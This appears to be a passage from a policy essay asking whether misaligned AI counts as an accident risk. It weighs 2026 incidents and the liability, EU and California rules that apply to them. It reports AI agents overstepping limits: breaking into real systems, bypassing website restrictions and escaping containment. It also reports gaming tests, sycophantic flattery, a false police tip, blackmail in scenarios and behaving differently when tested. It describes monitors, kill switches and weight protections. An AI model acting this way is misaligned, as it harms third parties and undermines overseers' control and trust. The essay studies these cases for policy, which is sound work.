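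Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and did not label any work as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share after three rounds was 12 per cent. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment with teams, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning when the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20 per cent when it had no label.

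Whether the agents acquired a lasting inclination to cheat is less clear. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, against 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A goal that disappears when the conversation ends is unlikely to sustain an attempt to take over the world, although a system with a long memory might keep it.

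Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. The results are strong evidence that approval by an automatic check can spread a forbidden behaviour, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens in companies that use agents.

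### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This is close to the theoretical case in which a system keeps improving on a measurable target while the things the target leaves out get worse.

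OpenAI did not intend its model to be sycophantic, and its written specification had a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model with clearly different goals from the ones it wanted. "Goals" may be too strong a word, because a tendency to please people doesn't require a plan, but the model's behavior did depart from the specification.

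It is harder to say whether anyone foresaw the harm. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it before launch. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

I think "accident" fits, with some negligence. The testers' unease was vague, and a reasonable manager might have discounted it, but a company that has written down a fault it wants to avoid ought to test for it. The checks that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests of the model's own misbehaviour, such as deception, served more to track progress.

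OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have used the faulty version in the meantime. The incident resembles an ordinary product recall, and the model did nothing to prevent the rollback.

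### Claude on real websites

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the models' instructions falsely described the environment as a simulation without internet access.

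People wanted the models to attack something, but not a real company. This resembles a familiar kind of accident, although the models may have behaved no better with correct information. When Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic therefore called the behaviour misaligned, but added that the models had stuck to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to conceal the evidence or coordinate with other agents.

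A second group of cases was harder to blame on a faulty test environment. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude running commands on other people's servers, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the break-ins.

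In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes it as writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields blank, and the police treated the tip as spam. It is hard to see what a system could gain from misleading a murder investigation, and the tip looks more like a form filled in without regard to its purpose. An incompetent agent could submit the same form as a scheming one, so the action alone doesn't show whether the system intended harm.

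In the other categories, Claude got around restrictions that kept it from completing a task. This is closer to the behaviour that theorists of misaligned AI expect, in which a system treats a restriction as one more problem to solve. But Claude was going too far in carrying out a task that somebody had given it, which is different from pursuing a purpose of its own, although the difference may not matter to the owner of the website.

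Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and, when it finds one, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic could have taken these precautions before the first incident. If any case happened after the July disclosure, it is hard to argue that nobody could have expected it.

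### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had several warnings before its pause in September 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that the company had trained to work on a task for a long time. Its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and employees who used it saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and developed new tests. In August the company said it had paused some training for two weeks after a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Fortune, OpenAI planned for automatic monitors to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they would have to pause the training or test.

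On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quotes Pachocki as conceding that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the essay as a promise that OpenAI would hold back further scaling unilaterally if necessary.

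Two weeks later, an internal research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had also failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the changes it had made since the incident. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

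Nobody intended the escape, but the warnings in July, August and early September had made the risk known. Under Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme, it was therefore an accident in the strict sense, a harm that people knew was possible and did not want. The warnings also lend some support to Krueger's complaint about negligence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September after the company's containment had failed, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training of this kind. Other dangerous industries already use such documents.

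A stop button that doesn't work is harder to excuse than an imperfect safety case, because engineers have long known how to test stop buttons. A defender of an imperfect safety case could fairly argue that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for AI, and OpenAI itself calls rigorous safety cases an aspiration.

The escape resembles what people fear from a superintelligence more than flattery does, because the system got past a barrier its developers had put around it. But internet access is useful for many purposes, most of them harmless, and getting it is very different from resisting developers' efforts to take it away.

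### Whether the tests can be trusted

Many of the most alarming results come from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, although the usual worry is that models will behave better when they recognise a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect purposes shifted its performance in opposite directions.

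Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how often agents misbehave in practice. But if a model's behaviour depends on what it guesses the examiners want, a good result may mean that it guessed correctly. The problem is worse with Anthropic's most recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) points out that in 43 per cent of one set of test transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. The user complains that Anthropic says little about whether this makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

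Signs of progress are harder to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested. If a new model breaks out of its test environment far less often than its predecessor did, some of the improvement may be real, but some may arise because the new model detects tests more often and behaves better when it does.

Tests have also produced the clearest examples of AI acting like an opponent. In earlier work, Anthropic found that leading models took harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Its newer case studies describe models acting on their own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or steer a human colleague. A model that blackmails someone is using a threat to achieve something, rather than making a mistake.

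Yet Anthropic now favours an explanation that would make Claude's blackmail threats almost purely accidental. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. It says newer models no longer do it. If the explanation is right, the models learned to act like villains from stories and warnings that nobody had included for that purpose. But removing the behaviour doesn't prove that Anthropic has correctly identified its cause.

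### Which classification the evidence favours

The table applies the three questions to the main cases.

| Case | Did a person intend the harm? | Did anyone foresee it? | Did the system aim at it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training on insecure code | No | Not before the first study | Unclear |
| Sabotage after reward hacking | No | The cheating, but not all that followed | Apparently, in some tests |
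| Cheating that spread between agents | No | Yes, as a possibility to test | At passing the test, against the rules |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | No | In part | Probably not |
| Break-ins during Claude's hacking tests | Only against simulated targets | Apparently not | At the break-ins, yes |
| Claude's actions on websites | No | Increasingly | Usually at finishing a task |
| Escape at OpenAI | No | Yes, in general terms | At access, but not clearly at harm |

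The first column supports the catalogues' classification of misaligned AI as an accident risk, because in every case the developers did not want the harm or potential harm. This is partly a selection effect, since companies report "unintended" actions separately from deliberate misuse. But these cases establish that capable systems can acquire unwanted behaviour in several ways, which was largely a theoretical claim when Bostrom wrote his list.

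The word "accident" now fits the second column less comfortably, because developers expect more misalignment and build monitors, rehearse halts and write procedures for investigating it. An event can still be an accident even if people prepared for it, as with fires. But as warnings accumulate, it becomes more important to ask what a company did about them.

These incidents don't prove that a superintelligence would try to take control. The argument that it would depends on the system having a lasting goal about the distant future and defending that goal against correction. Existing systems mostly misbehave within one task, and people were able to withdraw the flattering update, disconnect the test environments and stop training. Those systems were much weaker than a superintelligence, so these corrections don't show that people could correct one. It is uncertain whether more capable systems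 will have more stable goals or simply follow instructions better.

The accident classification would gain support if investigators kept tracing misbehaviour to particular mistakes, such as a bad reward or a misleading instruction, and if correcting the mistake removed the behaviour in real use as well as in tests. It would lose support if investigators found that developers had released a specific system knowing it was likely to do serious harm. Such harm would still be an accident in the engineers' sense, but at some point a court might call it recklessness.

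Evidence about companies bears on the structural view more than evidence about models does. Records that managers skipped a containment test because a rival was about to release a product would support the view, as would a drop in incidents when several companies slowed down together. If a company with no serious competitors had just as many incidents, competition would look less important and technical ignorance more so. The disclosures of 2026 mostly cover what the models did and which safeguard failed, and contain much less about why a company had not fixed the safeguard earlier.

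The case for a separate class would be much stronger if a system pursued the same unassigned goal across unrelated tasks, hid it from monitors and acted to preserve it through retraining. Researchers would need to find this behaviour in a system they had not trained or prompted to show it, and check that it persisted after small changes of wording. Vaid's agents fail this last check, since one line about an audit changed what many of them did. The models in Anthropic's break-ins also fall short, because they made no attempt to hide. If much more capable systems continued to fall short in these ways, there would be a stronger case for treating misaligned AI as a badly made machine rather than an opponent.

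## Whether the label changes what is done

The practical reason to sort risks by origin is that some remedies depend on it. But several of the most useful remedies work whatever the origin. In law, how much harm was done or how careful a company was often matters more than whether anyone intended the harm.

### Remedies for accidents, misuse and competition

The usual remedy for accidents is safety engineering, which includes testing carefully and investigating near misses. This approach assumes that developers want to avoid the harm and mainly need to find out how.

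In cases of misuse, someone wants to cause harm, so knowing more would only help them do it. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) look for points at which misuse can be interrupted. Before any harm occurs, developers can make a model bad at dangerous tasks, filter its answers or check who their customers are. Governments can control things AI can't supply, such as the ingredients of a toxin it designed. Afterwards, courts can punish the culprit, which may deter others.

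These restrictions also hinder people who mean no harm. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 once refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell therefore favour limiting AI capabilities only when other measures are insufficient, the possible harm is great and the limits can be narrow. Correcting a faulty reward takes nothing away from honest customers.

For structural risk, the usual proposals are shared rules and liability. If precautions put a company at a disadvantage, requiring its competitors to take them too removes the disadvantage. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does to others, which gives it a reason to be careful even if its rivals are not. Neither provides a method for building a safe system, so they complement technical work but can't replace it.

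### Measures with one purpose or several

Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, helps reduce the risks from misuse, misalignment and competition. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's filters and customer checks. A misaligned model might copy its own weights to a computer outside the company, where its developers couldn't shut it down. Theft also helps rivals catch up, and in the racing model a leader takes fewer precautions when its rivals are close behind.

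The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code for the European Commission, to give developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code uses one definition for the removal of weights "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor", and its "insider threats" include AI models as well as spies and disgruntled employees. Developers who sign the Code must also guard against outside attackers, including groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros to spend. They agree to keep a register of every copy of an unreleased model's weights, encrypt the weights and limit access to them.

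Some of the precautions in the Code work mainly against one kind of threat. Background checks may catch a spy but not a model. A sandbox, which is a closed environment for running a model, makes it harder for the model to copy itself but doesn't stop a thief with an employee's password. Protecting the weights also doesn't stop a model from doing harm where it is. For example, an agent with internet access can attack another company's computers without moving its weights.

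Checking customers' identities helps only against misuse. It might have kept the Aum Shinrikyo sect from using a model, but the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during the companies' own tests, which involved no customers.

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts assessed 27 measures and judged many of them effective against several kinds of risk. One of the three that stood out was reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. These are opinions rather than measurements, but a reporting system does have the advantage that people can use it before they know whether the harm was deliberate.

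### How much fault an accident involves

The single word "accident" covers harm nobody wanted, but lawyers distinguish several degrees of fault. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), which many US states have drawn on, lists four. Strict liability is a fifth possibility, under which people are responsible for harm even without fault.

| Basis of responsibility | What it requires | Example with AI |
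|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants the harm | A terrorist uses a model to help make a virus |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the harm | A developer releases a system that it is sure will kill people, although it doesn't want them to die |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | An executive learns that containment has failed and continues training because a rival is close |
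| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't | Nobody thinks to check whether the stop button works |
| Strict liability | No fault | A system causes harm that even a very careful developer could not have found in testing |

A disaster could count as an accident in the engineers' sense under any row but the first. If the developers foresaw that it might happen and went ahead, recklessness fits best. The second row doesn't apply to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, because they aren't practically certain of it. But recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustifiable, and no fixed percentage determines whether it is. Pulling the trigger of a revolver aimed at a friend is reckless even if only one of its six chambers is loaded, whereas a surgeon may be justified in taking the same risk with a dying patient.

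AI developers would compare themselves to the surgeon, and might argue that their system could cure diseases or that a less careful company would otherwise build it first. However, the surgeon's patient has agreed to the operation and will benefit if it succeeds, while most of the people at risk from an AI system have not agreed to the risk. Krueger's worry that "accident" excuses negligence applies to ordinary speech rather than law, because a lawyer who hears that a disaster was an accident still has to ask how much fault was involved.

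Recklessness depends on awareness of the danger. An executive's public warnings are evidence of that awareness, while an executive who never thought about the danger may only have been negligent. Lawyers might therefore advise executives to keep quiet. The EU's Code reduces this problem a little, because reporting a serious incident under it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

AI also makes it unclear whose state of mind matters. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company's AI agents broke California's computer crime law when they hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The law applies to people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission. The agents may in some sense have known what they were doing, but nobody at OpenAI had asked them to.

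### Paying for a disaster in advance

Most lawsuits over accidents are about negligence. The victims have to show that the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution, which is difficult if nobody knows which precautions would make advanced AI safe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes treating the training and deployment of the most advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that developers would be strictly liable for the harm. They would then have a reason to look for precautions that no court had thought of.

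No court can order compensation after human extinction, though, and no company can pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Weil therefore proposes that when a system does limited harm but could easily have done much more, the court should add punitive damages for the risk of the larger catastrophe. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award such damages, and Weil would drop that requirement.

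For example, suppose a new system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, close to the figure that US agencies use, the expected loss is 0.000001 × 8 billion × $10 million, or $80 billion. Now suppose there is an even chance that the system will first cause a smaller accident that ends in court. Punitive damages of $160 billion in that case would make the developer expect to pay $80 billion, the same as the expected loss. If the chance of a smaller accident is only one in ten, the damages have to be $800 billion.

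Hardly any company could pay that, and a company has no financial reason to care about losses greater than what it owns. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, so they would have to satisfy an insurer before taking the risk. But some states, including California, don't let insurers cover punitive damages. The US Supreme Court also held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensatory damages. And someone would have to convince a jury that the chance of extinction was one in a million, rather than one in a thousand or zero.

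Weil's proposal also faces a difficulty specific to misaligned superintelligence, because it depends on smaller accidents that resemble the catastrophe and happen before it. A system that behaved well until it was sure of winning would cause no such accidents, so its developer would never have to pay damages. The proposal is therefore better suited to misaligned AI that malfunctions as a faulty machine does than to AI that deliberately hides its aims until it can win.

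In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI policy writer Dean Ball proposes that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Companies would know the rules beforehand instead of waiting for juries to create them after a disaster. But the private bodies might compete for business by being lenient.

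Under Ball's proposal, a lot of money could depend on the label. Suppose a customer tells an agent to do whatever it takes to win a contract, and the agent breaks into a rival's computers to read the rival's bid. The developer would call this misuse to bring it under the protection, while the customer would call it misalignment.

The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for such a law after the incidents with agents. The Product Liability Directive remains, but Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, points out in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that it lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether it is enough for an AI company to say "I didn't want this to happen", or whether regulators should examine what the company did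 to prevent it. If saying so were enough, calling an escape an accident would be a complete defence, and companies would have less reason to prevent escapes.

### How rules divide the two risks

The EU's Code requires every signatory to consider four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers. It lists loss of control separately from CBRN dangers, but does not divide the two by intent. The CBRN entry covers "attacks or accidents". The loss of control entry gives misalignment as one possible cause, but would also cover a model that somebody had deliberately set free.

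Signatories follow the same process for all four risks. They analyse each one, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and hold back or change a model whose risk exceeds that level. The details differ, especially in testing. To assess misuse, testers should be at least as good as a likely attacker at getting dangerous help out of a model. They also have to guard against a model deliberately doing badly on a test, which is mainly a misalignment concern.

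Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the type of harm, not its cause. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Basing deadlines on harm is sensible because a company that discovers a breach may need weeks to find out whether a thief, a customer or the model itself caused it.

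California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, is closer to the catalogues' division. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

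The first of these is largely misuse and the third largely misalignment, but SB 53 applies regardless of what anyone intended. The risk must be foreseeable, however, so the law would cover a disaster that developers knew might happen but not one that nobody could have expected, which is the clearest kind of accident under one of the 2016 definitions.

SB 53 also leaves intent out of its definition of a critical safety incident, which developers normally have to report within 15 days. Loss of control or theft of model weights counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by the model counts even without injury if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to produce it doesn't count. An escape that hurt nobody and involved no deception would probably not be reportable in California, although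 in the EU it could be a serious cybersecurity breach. The European rule is better for a danger that may give few warnings, because people can still learn from escapes that do no harm.

Companies separate misuse from misalignment most clearly when they choose safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Once a model reaches a threshold, the framework suggests one set of safeguards against malicious users and another against a misaligned model, along with security controls. The same hacking ability can therefore trigger both sets. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, treats misuse and misalignment as separate risks before safeguards are chosen. Its test for misalignment is whether a model reasons well enough to undermine human control, and it proposes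 monitoring the model's written reasoning as an early safeguard. Neither framework requires a company to decide whether a misaligned model would be an "accident".

### The dispute over the research exemption

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have given the European Commission its first chance to show how such rules work in practice. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most advanced models since 2 August, and can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's questions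 cover whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing or development before a model is "placed on the market or put into service", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Legislators wanted to protect freedom of science and innovation. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption clearly covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). He considers it a stretch to argue that an agent was put into service because it escaped during development.

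An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison fits the harm well, but it reveals a weakness in the Commission's position, because laboratory safety rules apply before a virus escapes, when they can do the most good. If the Act applied only after an escape, two equally careless companies would have different duties because one had been lucky.

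The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Nobody intended the agents to hack Hugging Face, so the fact that the escape was accidental may help the companies argue that the exemption still applies.

In September the Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce risks, including loss of control, applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which also covers development before a model reaches the market. The companies could answer that a voluntary code can't extend the Act. Gori sees no consensus among experts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act to simplify its application, and the argument has continued since.

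The dispute is about when a developer's duties begin, and nobody in it needs to claim that the companies wanted the break-ins. The timing matters more for misaligned AI than for misuse. Customers can generally misuse a model only after its release, so a law about products can address most misuse in time. A misaligned model can do harm while it is still in the laboratory, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can't withdraw a model from the market before its release. SB 53 deals with this more directly by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model will get around human oversight. But its fines are capped at a million dollars per violation, which is very little for companies of this size.

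### Dividing the budget

The AI Office needs staff to enforce these duties. In 2026, before it had its full powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit and 200 overall. They also wanted the Office to pay much better, because it competes for staff with the companies it supervises.

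With so few people, it matters how they divide their time. The Code expects those who test a model to have expertise in the particular risk. A biologist who can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen may be unable to tell whether the model is hiding its abilities. An office that assigned all its specialists to weapons could therefore miss signs of misalignment. Loss of control is getting separate attention, since on 9 October the European Commission specially convened its scientific panel to discuss such incidents, along with self-improving AI and how well people can monitor models. The distinction between misalignment and misuse helps here, but the word "accident" adds little, since a biologist studying laboratory leaks also works on accidents.

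Separate budgets for emergency planning can be wasteful. GCRI's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, an introduction to a 2023 report by Rumtin Sepasspour, recommends that governments prepare for several catastrophes together, as they already do for smaller disasters. Warning systems, stores of food and plans for public communication are useful in a pandemic or a war, however it began. If the earlier calculation about layers of defence is roughly right and most of the protection against a misaligned superintelligence has to come from prevention, these measures would be much less useful there.
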